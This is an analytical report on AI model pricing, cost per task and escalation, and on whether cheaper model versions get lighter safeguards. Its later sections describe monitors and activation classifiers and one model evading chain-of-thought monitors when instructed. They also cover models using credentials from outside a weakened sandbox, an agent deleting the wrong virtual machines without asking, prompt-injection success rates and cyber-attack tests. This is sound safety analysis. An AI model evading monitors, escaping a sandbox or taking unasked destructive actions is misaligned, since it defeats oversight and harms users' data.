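| Fable 5, maximum | 70.5% | $17.32 | $24.57 | $1,818 |

The table omits Grok 4.5, a competitor's model that would displace Terra and Opus 5 at high effort. Cursor found that Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code, which gave the model an unfair advantage.

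Luna reached 87% of Fable 5's score for about 2% of the cost, so at the top of the frontier most of the cost goes toward the last few points. A model on the frontier can still be poor value. Sending half of all tasks to Opus 5 at high effort and half at extra high would cost $5.63 per task and score about 68.0%, which is a lower cost and a higher score than Sol's.

Paying for more effort can also lower a model's score. The testing company Vals.ai ran Opus 5 on Vibe Code Bench, a programming test, at all five effort settings. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the score rose from 76.7% at low effort to 89.8% at high, then fell to about 88% at the two most expensive settings. Vals.ai found that the top settings tended to produce more complicated solutions, which contained errors more often.

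By December, Cursor had moved to a harder test, CursorBench 4.1. Among Anthropic's models, the small Haiku 5.5 was at the cheap end of the frontier, scoring up to 48.4% at $1.14 per task. Opus 5.5 was in the middle, scoring up to 58.1% at $11.88. Fable 5.2 was only at the top, scoring 58.8% at $17.84 and 61.3% at $48.11. Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic places between Haiku and Opus, wasn't on the frontier at any setting.

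Competitors can push a whole model family off the cost-performance frontier. In the same results, Cursor reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 65.4% at $10.67, which is higher than Fable 5.2's best score at less than a quarter of the cost.

### Token prices since 2025

The price lists show that Anthropic sometimes lowers the price of a tier, while OpenAI has mainly moved capability into cheaper tiers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds* records Anthropic's largest such cut, in November 2025. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the new Sol and Luna cost at most half as much as the models they replaced and did better on benchmarks.

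| Version | Date | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | $15 | $75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | $25 (reported) | $125 (reported) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Price in June 2026 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
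| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2 | $10 |

Anthropic said that Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which is consistent with the reported price of Mythos Preview. It also described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. If the reported figures are right, a vetted user paid 60% less per token for similar or better capability about two months later.

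### From price per token to cost per task

To find the cost of a task, a customer multiplies each kind of token by its price:

cost = new input × input price + cached input × cache price + output × output price

Cached input is text the model has already processed. A model that works in steps, such as a coding agent, normally receives the whole conversation again at every step. The company can store the results of its earlier computation and charge much less for the repeated text.

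Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. After 50 steps the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received 2.55 million tokens of input, because each step resends the earlier material. At Fable 5.2's full input price, that would cost $20.40. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from a company that tests models independently, lists a 98% discount on cached input. With the discount, the same input costs about $1.19, excluding any charge for storing it.

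Actual use is similarly lopsided. When Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 on its Intelligence Index, the model processed 28.3 billion input tokens and generated 275 million output tokens, a ratio of about 100 to 1. On work like this, the cache price can matter more than the input and output prices companies usually advertise.

The number of tokens varies just as widely. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same list prices. Yet OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. Nearly all of that 20-fold difference must then come from how many tokens each model read and wrote. The effort setting could explain much of it. On CursorBench 4.1, Fable 5.2 cost $48.11 per task at maximum effort and $5.01 at medium, where it scored seven points lower.

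A model with a lower token price can cost more to use. Claude Sonnet 5 launched at a regular price of $3 and $15, 40% below Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*, Artificial Analysis measured $2.29 per task for Sonnet 5 at regular prices and $1.97 for Opus 4.8. On some office tasks, Sonnet 5 went through about three times as many rounds of work as its predecessor. By the time Opus 5 came out, Artificial Analysis put Sonnet 5 at $1.53 per task, a third less. Anthropic was offering a temporary discount of the same size.

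The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also change the cost of using a model without changing its listed price. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it kept the price per token but introduced a tokenizer that produced roughly 30% more tokens from the same text, so reading a document costs roughly 30% more.

Anthropic promised in June that Fable 5 would lower the overall cost per task. It did for customers who wanted the old level of quality and turned the effort down, but customers who wanted the best available answer paid more. On CursorBench 3.2, Fable 5 at low effort scored 62.1% for $4.46, while Opus 4.8 needed maximum effort and $5.77 to reach 62.3%. However, The Decoder reports that a full run of the Intelligence Index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. This matches the two-to-one ratio of their token prices, so Fable 5 saved nothing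 on tokens there.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis found Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%. Fable 5.2 later averaged $26.54 and 44 minutes per task, but on a revised index whose costs aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both versions of CursorBench, so its results show roughly how much the harder test raised costs. Sol's cost at maximum effort rose by a third from version 3.2 to version 4.1. The cost of the best Fable model rose to 2.8 times its earlier level, even though token prices were 20% lower. Fable 5.2 evidently does much more work than Fable 5 when a customer allows it.

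The Decoder notes that customers also pay for requests that safeguards reroute from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. A customer whose request is wrongly blocked is therefore still billed, but gets a lower-quality answer.

### Trying the cheaper model first

A customer can use escalation, which means giving each task to the cheaper model, checking the result and passing only the failures to the stronger one.

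Opus 5 can attempt every task first, at $8.23 each, and Fable 5 can then attempt the 30% that Opus 5 fails, at another $17.32 each. The average cost per task is 8.23 + 0.30 × 17.32 = $13.43, plus the cost of checking Opus 5's work. If the check is perfect, the pair solves at least as many tasks as Fable 5 alone, because Opus 5's successes all count and Fable 5 attempts the rest.

The general rule follows from the same sum. Let c_small and c_large be the two models' costs per task, and p_small the share of tasks the cheaper model solves. Escalation costs less than always using the stronger model if

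c_small + check + (1 − p_small) × c_large < c_large

Subtracting (1 − p_small) × c_large from both sides leaves

c_small + check < p_small × c_large

The right-hand side is what the customer saves by not running the stronger model on tasks the cheaper one has already solved. For Opus 5 and Fable 5, this is 0.70 × $17.32 = $12.12, so escalation saves money only if a check costs less than $3.89.

A much cheaper first model leaves more room for the cost of checks. Luna solved fewer tasks than Opus 5 but cost $0.39 per task. Starting with Luna and escalating to Fable 5 would cost $7.13 per task, and would still save money with checks costing up to $10.19.

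Checking costs depend on the work. A programmer with a good set of automated tests can check a result for almost nothing, while a lawyer's reading of a contract can cost more than either model. Fable 5 failed nearly 30% of these tasks, so a careful customer would check its answers too. The rule then becomes

c_small + (1 − p_small) × check < p_small × c_large

because only the escalated tasks need an additional check. For Opus 5 and Fable 5, this raises the limit on the cost of a check from $3.89 to about $13.

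The rule also assumes that the check catches every failure, but models are poor at flagging their own. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses at a factual question when it doesn't know the answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that, at maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Sol guessed 55% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 59%. Opus 5 guessed 50% of the time. A customer who relies on the cheaper model to report its own failures will therefore miss many errors, and paying for the flagship doesn't remove the problem.

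Even a few undetected errors can cancel the saving. Using Luna followed by Fable 5 saves $10.19 per task before the cost of checking. If the pair lets through one more bad answer per 100 tasks than Fable 5 alone would, and each bad answer costs more than $1,019 to fix, the customer loses money. An error that expensive might be unlikely in a draft email but likely in a change to a payment system. The cheaper model can also do damage before any check takes place. If it deletes a customer's records, the stronger model can't restore them by trying the task again.

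Long tasks make escalation less attractive because the cheaper model fails more of them. If both models' costs grow in proportion to task length and checking is free, trying a model that costs a fifth as much as the stronger one saves money only when it succeeds more than 20% of the time. Under METR's constant-risk formula from the previous section, P = 2^(−t/h), that means tasks shorter than about 2.3 times the cheaper model's time horizon. If it costs half as much as the stronger model, the limit is one time horizon. Failed attempts also take time, which matters when a single attempt can last most of an hour.

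Customers can avoid many failed attempts by judging a task's difficulty in advance. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic advises people to start with Opus 5.5 for most work and move up to Fable or Mythos for harder tasks. Fable 5.2 can also advise a smaller model that gets stuck, or plan a project and delegate the simpler parts. The customer then pays the high price for only some of the tokens, but all of these arrangements still require noticing when the cheaper model is wrong.

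The arithmetic of escalation works for attackers too, and an attacker can often check automatically whether an exploit succeeded.

### How quickly a cheaper version catches up

OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol about eleven weeks later. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, its own test of difficult everyday tasks, at about a seventh of the cost. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within 0.5 points of the new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. According to Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed that its previous cheap model, GPT-6.1 Sol, matched GPT-6 Astra on a software-engineering test at about a fifth of the cost.

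Companies choose which results to advertise, so independent measurements are better evidence. Artificial Analysis (2026) weights coding, science, knowledge work and general ability at 25% each in its current index. Private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55, two points behind GPT-6 Astra. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's 57 at about 15% of the cost per task. That supports OpenAI's broad claim about the September flagship.

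Sol, the cheaper version, caught up with the old flagship on average, but it trails the new one, GPT-6.2 Astra, by about five points on the whole index. Astra gained five points over its predecessor, although it and Sol are almost level on FrontierCode. Sol also lost three points on Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents, mainly because it left out key facts more often when answering questions about code.

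Much of the saving comes from Sol's lower token prices. Its new input and output cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's, and its cached input costs a tenth as much ($0.10 per million tokens against $1). Sol's total cost was 15% of Astra's, which is between those two ratios, so Sol could have reached it without using fewer tokens. On FrontierCode, Sol was compared with GPT-6.2 Astra, and all three of Sol's prices are a quarter of that model's. Sol's total cost there was a fifth of Astra's, so it must have used roughly 20% fewer tokens.

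Anthropic's Opus 5 caught up with Fable 5 in a similar way, but with smaller savings. It scored 61 on the version of the Intelligence Index in use that summer, one point above Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts the average cost per task at $2.03 for Opus 5 and $2.75 for Fable 5. That is a saving of 26% on the index, compared with 52% on CursorBench.

Epoch AI, a research institute, ranked the two models slightly differently. The Decoder reports that Epoch gave Fable 5 an overall capability score of 161 and Opus 5 a score of 159, but scored both at 161 on software engineering. Fable 5 also remained better at recalling facts. A programmer could switch to Opus 5 with little loss, but someone who relied on Fable 5's knowledge had more reason to keep paying for it.

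These launches are a poor basis for an annual rate. If the cost fell to 15% of its previous level every eleven weeks, the same capability would be about 10,000 times cheaper after a year. Studies covering longer periods find much slower declines, though their estimates differ by large factors because they measure different things.

Epoch AI took milestones such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each one. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, the small model Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12. In Epoch AI's fitted trend, the price for that milestone fell 40-fold per year, while the rates for other milestones ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Epoch AI found the fastest falls in the last year of its data, which it says ended in March 2025, and was unsure whether they would continue.

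These figures are prices per token, but newer models write far more tokens per question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied each model's token use by its prices to get the cost of running a whole benchmark. Using only the models on the efficient frontier, they estimated that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025 in science, mathematics and software engineering, though the software estimate is based on few models. High scores became cheaper faster than low ones. On the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold per year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

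Over the same period, running the best available model became 3 to 18 times more expensive per year. About half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending per run. A fixed level of capability can get cheaper while the best models get more expensive to run, because the best models do more work. Fable's rising cost per task fits that pattern. OpenAI's latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not. OpenAI reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost.

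*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked token prices by market tier. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models (annual falls of about 47% and 36%), while flagship prices showed almost no trend. These rates appear slower than Epoch's because a tier's price can stay the same while its models improve. Customers get nearly all of the fall in price if they accept last year's capability, but little of it if they always buy the flagship.

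### What sets the price

Companies publish their prices but not their running costs, so the reasons for a price must be inferred from indirect evidence. Some of that evidence points to running costs. OpenAI attributed the low prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna to better caching and inference, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling prices across the market. They assumed that open models, which any company can host, sell close to cost, and then adjusted for cheaper hardware. They attributed the remaining fall, roughly threefold per year, to better algorithms, which had a larger effect than either hardware or competition.

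A price change in July is harder to explain by running costs. Between two editions of Cursor's table, the cost per task of GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum effort fell from $1.97 to $0.39, on the same number of tokens. Terra's fell by 20% and Sol's didn't change. A general improvement in how OpenAI runs its models should have helped all three. An 80% cut on only the cheapest model looks more like an attempt to win customers in the part of the market with the most low-priced rivals. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that one such rival, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost $0.03 per task on a set of business tasks, while Fable 5 cost $3.48 and scored 12 points higher.

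Competition has also affected flagship prices. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today* reports that OpenAI made the cut in June 2025, after Google had offered a similar model for much less. Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same token prices. Anthropic cut Fable's by a fifth on 9 November 2026, and eight days later OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra at Fable's new price. Two companies with different models are unlikely to have identical running costs, so one was probably matching the other's prices.

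Scarce computing capacity leads mainly to limits on use rather than higher prices. In June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks. In November, it let Pro subscribers use Fable for at most half of their weekly allowance. Anthropic wouldn't need such limits if price alone balanced supply and demand. Fast mode is an exception. It doubles the price of a model with the same weights and the same computation for each token, so the extra money presumably pays for hardware that serves fewer customers at once.

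Anthropic charges the same price for Mythos and Fable, though some vetted security companies would surely pay more for Mythos. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't simply charge the most each customer would pay.

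## Should cheaper versions have lighter safeguards?

OpenAI bases a model's safeguards on what the model can do, whatever its price. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High-level model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce that risk before deploying it. A Critical-level model could open entirely new routes to severe harm, so it needs such safeguards during development too.

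Under the policy, the cheaper version sometimes goes on sale first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. GPT-6.1 Sol was already on sale.

GPT-5.6 was the first family in which OpenAI rated the smaller, faster models High in any category. OpenAI required each model's safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently, but it did not give all three models the same safeguards.

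### What Luna goes without

Sol, Terra and Luna all have a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, the safety reasoner, compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activations for warning signs, much as Fable's probes do. When one flags something, the system stops sending the answer until a separate check has determined whether the content is harmful. These classifiers also help select the conversations the safety reasoner reads. For Luna, that selection relies on an updated version of the topical classifiers OpenAI used with GPT-5.5.

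A flag from any one classifier triggers the safety reasoner. Sol and Terra have more classifiers, so their monitors should miss fewer harmful conversations than Luna's, though they probably also check more harmless ones. The size of the difference is unclear. On a set of difficult cases, OpenAI found that the whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cyber content, but it did not report results for each model.

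Luna's trained refusals, which work without the monitor, are about as strong as Sol's. The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses in OpenAI's tests. For harmless biology questions, a response is acceptable if the model doesn't refuse unnecessarily.

| Type of request | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe risk | 94.3 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Biology, dual use | 91.1 | 91.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
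| Biology, harmless | 98.9 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 91.7 |
| Cybersecurity, from real use | 98.1 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 92.8 |
| Cybersecurity, synthetic | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100 | 97.5 |

The three models' scores are never more than 1.5 points apart. All three gave slightly more unsafe answers than GPT-5.5 to the most dangerous biology questions, but they refused far fewer harmless ones. Their safeguards therefore differ mainly in the software around the models. When OpenAI updated Sol and Luna in August, it rated both High again and kept the same arrangement.

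### When siblings get different ratings

The two GPT-6.2 models have the same rating in cybersecurity and in biology, but not in AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment:

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | High | Below High |
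| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

OpenAI would have struggled to justify lighter cyber safeguards for GPT-6.2 Sol. It tested the models on flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine made public between June and August. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%. GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship and already a Critical model, did so in 31.5%. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on both new models and acknowledged that this made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

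Different safeguards make more sense for self-improvement, because much of that risk arises inside OpenAI. Before using Astra more widely for its own programming, the company evaluated the model's behaviour, isolated its research systems more strictly and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached High, but did not expect the precautions to be enough in the situations that mattered most.

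Two versions on either side of a rating threshold can be close in ability, though. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Its best estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and it concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. thezvi objected that the result was 2 or more in 32 of the 100 times Anthropic refitted its estimate. A day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

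Anthropic also sets some rules by model class, such as 30-day data retention for Mythos-class models. thezvi notes that Opus 4.8 stayed available on its earlier terms when Fable 5 arrived. Help Net Security describes an alternative to retention, a system that monitors prompts and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure. It is in private testing with companies including Salesforce and Stripe.

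Fable 5.2 launched with cyber safeguards similar to those on the cheaper Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, so Anthropic no longer treats a lower price tier as a reason for much lighter filtering in cybersecurity.

### Inferring a small model's limits from a large one's

OpenAI ran VulnLMP, its main test for Critical cyber ability, on GPT-5.6 Sol but not on Terra or Luna. In the test, Sol searched widely used and well-protected software for unknown flaws. It could follow many leads in parallel over several days. It found credible memory errors and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete exploit of critical severity. OpenAI extended this negative result to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and scored lower on proxy tests, such as its capture-the-flag challenges.

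The inference is reasonable if the sibling models learned from similar data by similar methods, and if the proxy tests require the same skills as the real task. It is safer still when the large model failed by a wide margin. The inference is fairly well supported for GPT-5.6, since Sol, Terra and Luna ranked in the same order on the capture-the-flag challenges and on ExploitGym. OpenAI also found that Sol's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work, and a smaller model is unlikely to do this better.

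It could fail where models in the same family rank differently on different skills. Terra's lead on the practical biology test may have been luck, but it is a reason not to assume that a cyber ranking also holds for biology. A small model might also outperform a general flagship if a company trains it further on exploits, so such a model needs its own test, as GPT-5.6-Cyber had.

The inference is much weaker across generations. GPT-6.2 Sol is the cheaper model of its pair, yet it beat the older flagship, GPT-6 Astra, by 19 points on the Chrome test. If OpenAI had ruled out an ability in GPT-6 Astra, that would not have shown that GPT-6.2 Sol lacked it too.

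OpenAI gave Sol a lot of computing time in VulnLMP, which strengthens the negative result. But a proxy test usually compares models over the same number of attempts, while an attacker has a fixed amount of money. On CursorBench 3.2, one attempt by Sol at maximum effort cost about as much as 15 by Luna, so Luna's lower score per attempt doesn't show which model would achieve more for $1,000.

Any doubt about the large model's result also applies to its smaller versions. Sol failed all the challenges in Irregular's hardest category, but there were only nine. If it had a 5% chance of solving each, it would still have failed all nine 63% of the time (0.95⁹). The result rules out frequent success but is weak evidence against occasional success.

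Anthropic reasons similarly about its smaller models, writing that Sonnet 5 does not advance the capability frontier set by its Opus and Mythos models. If that is right, Sonnet 5 should not have crossed a danger threshold that every Mythos model has stayed below. This doesn't show that Sonnet 5 can have lighter safeguards, because Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A weaker model could reach CB-1 too, and only testing that model directly can show whether it has.

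### Less harm, fewer false blocks and lower cost

A filter prevents harm only if the model could have done what the filter stopped. In the invented classifier example from earlier, the stricter setting caught nine more harmful requests per million and blocked 15,000 more harmless ones. If the model could have completed a third of the harmful requests, the stricter setting prevents three successes and blocks 5,000 harmless requests for each. If a weaker model could have completed only one in a hundred, the setting blocks about 167,000 harmless requests for each success prevented. A company could reasonably choose the stricter setting for the stronger model and the looser one for the weaker model.

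Customers whose legitimate requests are blocked also need another model to use. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, so the option to retry on a less capable model matters more. That option, like Anthropic's fallback, helps only if the other model blocks less. Lighter safeguards on an older or smaller model therefore make it easier to keep strict ones on the flagship, provided the other model is weak enough to handle the flagged requests safely.

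Monitoring can be expensive relative to a cheap model's price. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors all external use of the model with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power. If such a check cost 25 cents per million output tokens (another invented figure), it would add 0.5% to the output price of GPT-6 Astra and 50% to that of GPT-6 Luna.

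Cost is a weaker reason for leaving activation classifiers off GPT-5.6 Luna. The classifiers should need little extra computation. Developing them probably costs more, because activation patterns differ between models and OpenAI has to train and tune a separate classifier for each. But a company that expects to sell a model to millions of people can spread that cost across all of them.

### When a cheap model gets many attempts

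Someone with a cheap model can try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.95⁵). Five attempts for the price of one is realistic, judging from OpenAI's cost figures for GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra on FrontierCode 2.0. If the model cannot do the task at all, extra attempts don't help.

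Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands a program once tends to misunderstand it again. An average success rate of 5% can conceal very different situations:

| What lies behind an average of 5% | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% chance on every target | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| A 10% chance on half the targets, none on the rest | 5% | 20% | 44% | 50% |
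| Certain success on one target in 20, none on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Irregular's 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol look most like the middle row. Sol solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once and succeeded in 28% of attempts on average. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, its success rate on those seven was about 44%. Repeated attempts would greatly improve its chances on those seven but, as far as the test shows, would not help with the other four.

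With repeated attempts, Sol and the older GPT-5.5 each solved all 22 of Irregular's shorter challenges at least once, so this measure did not show the difference between the two models. But Sol's average success rate on the tasks that involved evading detection was 56%.

The UK AI Security Institute's results also support this. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 2 in 10 and Sol 7 in 10. At that rate, five independent attempts by GPT-5.5 would have a 67% chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt by Sol. But neither model finished Doing Life, a similar network with antivirus software on every machine and older protocols switched off. Sol reached step 21 of 23 three times, and GPT-5.5 reached it once. These comparisons are between successive flagships, so they show that repeated attempts can help but don't show how much they would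 help Luna. Infobae reports that no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges in the later tests of GPT-6.2.

An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts. If success is easy to check, each success costs, on average, the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. A cheaper model therefore saves the attacker money only if its cost per attempt is lower by a larger factor than its success rate is.

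In June, Opus 4.8 cost half as much per token as the stronger Claude model, Mythos 5, but succeeded a tenth as often on the Firefox test. If both used the same number of tokens, each successful exploit would cost five times as much with Opus. But in GPT-6.2, Sol costs a quarter as much per token as Astra and has nearly the same success rate on the Chrome test, so on the same assumption each success would cost a little over a quarter as much with Sol.

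The repeated-attempts argument against lighter cyber safeguards is therefore weak for Opus 4.8, at least if an attacker could choose between the two models, and strong for GPT-6.2 Sol. It should also be weaker in biology, because software can check an exploit in seconds, whereas finding out that a laboratory protocol is bad may take weeks. When OpenAI explains its biology thresholds, it also notes that experiments are costly and that one step with a low success rate can limit a whole project.

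OpenAI also looks for unsafe patterns across conversations, and repeated attempts to combine exploits can lead it to review, restrict or ban an account. Companies that build on its models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole service. For a cheap model, this kind of monitoring may be more useful than a stricter filter on each request.

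By that reasoning, Anthropic's choice to keep records of Mythos-class traffic specifically looks incomplete, because attempts are cheaper on weaker models. One justification for the choice is that repeated attempts don't give weaker models some of the abilities Mythos-class models have. For example, Mythos 5 achieved complete control of a program on OSS-Fuzz, which Opus 4.8 never did.

### Do cheaper versions behave as well on their own?

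Even when the user means no harm, a model can cause it while trying to complete a task, for instance by using a password it was never meant to have. A weaker model might do this less often because it has fewer skills, or more often because it is more careless.

Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test offers the most direct comparison, and Help Net Security also gives a figure for the cheaper Sonnet 5.5. The table shows how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

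| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% |

The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to mean anything. Sonnet 5.5, the cheapest of the three newest models, broke out more often, and its two-point difference from Mythos 5.2 is about three standard errors across more than 1,800 scenarios. But the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is much larger than any difference among the three newest models. A customer worried about this behaviour should therefore care more about how recent a model is than about its price. An old flagship still in service may need closer supervision than a new small model.

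The models rank differently on other measures, and neither the strongest nor the cheapest is reliably the best behaved. Anthropic rated the overall level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, even though Mythos 5 did so badly in the sandbox. It expected the same of Fable 5. It judged that Sonnet 5 posed very low alignment risk, but more than earlier Sonnet models had. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

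OpenAI's evidence on GPT-5.6 comes mostly from the flagship, Sol. The company simulated Sol's work as a coding agent and found that it took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one case during internal use, Sol could not find three virtual machines a user had asked it to delete. It ran the cleanup on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute also ran their alignment tests on Sol.

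Those results don't carry over to Terra and Luna the way a failed cyber test might. A smaller model is usually less capable than a larger one, but there is no similar reason to expect it to be more obedient. OpenAI tested whether models could finish a difficult coding task without overwriting a user's changes, and its larger models generally did better than Terra and Luna. Larger models also tended to make fewer factual errors.

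Terra had one advantage over Sol in that it was less able to control its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before an answer. OpenAI's monitors read this text, and a model that can shape it at will could hide its intentions. When its reasoning ran to about 5,000 tokens, Sol followed instructions about the form of that reasoning in 1.3% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra's ability to do so remained as low as that of earlier models.

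GPT-6 Astra showed the same tension. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to. This supports monitoring a flagship more heavily even if its observed behaviour is better, because the observations are less reliable.

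OpenAI has since published more about its cheaper models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October safety card that covers tests of whether they obey restrictions, respond to warnings and deceive users about obstacles the models meet.

### Attacks hidden in what a model reads

The rule that weaker models need less protection applies poorly to prompt injection, because the victim is the customer whose model reads the hidden instructions.

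Terra was harder to fool than the other two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna. Luna did worst, but only about 10% of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with 30% against GPT-5.4, an earlier flagship, so newer training again mattered more than size. On an easier set of attacks through connected services, all three GPT-5.6 models resisted at least 99.9%.

The stronger model, Fable 5, resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests. Digital Applied reports that in coding tasks, attackers who adapted their methods and had 200 attempts per scenario succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. If those are rates per attempt and the attempts are independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5 and an 88% chance against Opus 4.8.

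This kind of attacker can easily put the same hidden text on thousands of pages and wait. Customers also have good reason to use cheap models to read large amounts of unfamiliar material, such as incoming email. If an attack succeeds, the damage depends on what the customer has allowed the model to do. A model far too weak to write a browser exploit can still forward a confidential file if it has access to the file and an email account.

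## Do the safeguards keep restricted capabilities out of public reach?

GPT-6.2 Astra is on general sale, and without its public safeguards it can break unaided into a simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK AI Security Institute spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and the fastest cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship OpenAI launched in July, never succeeded.

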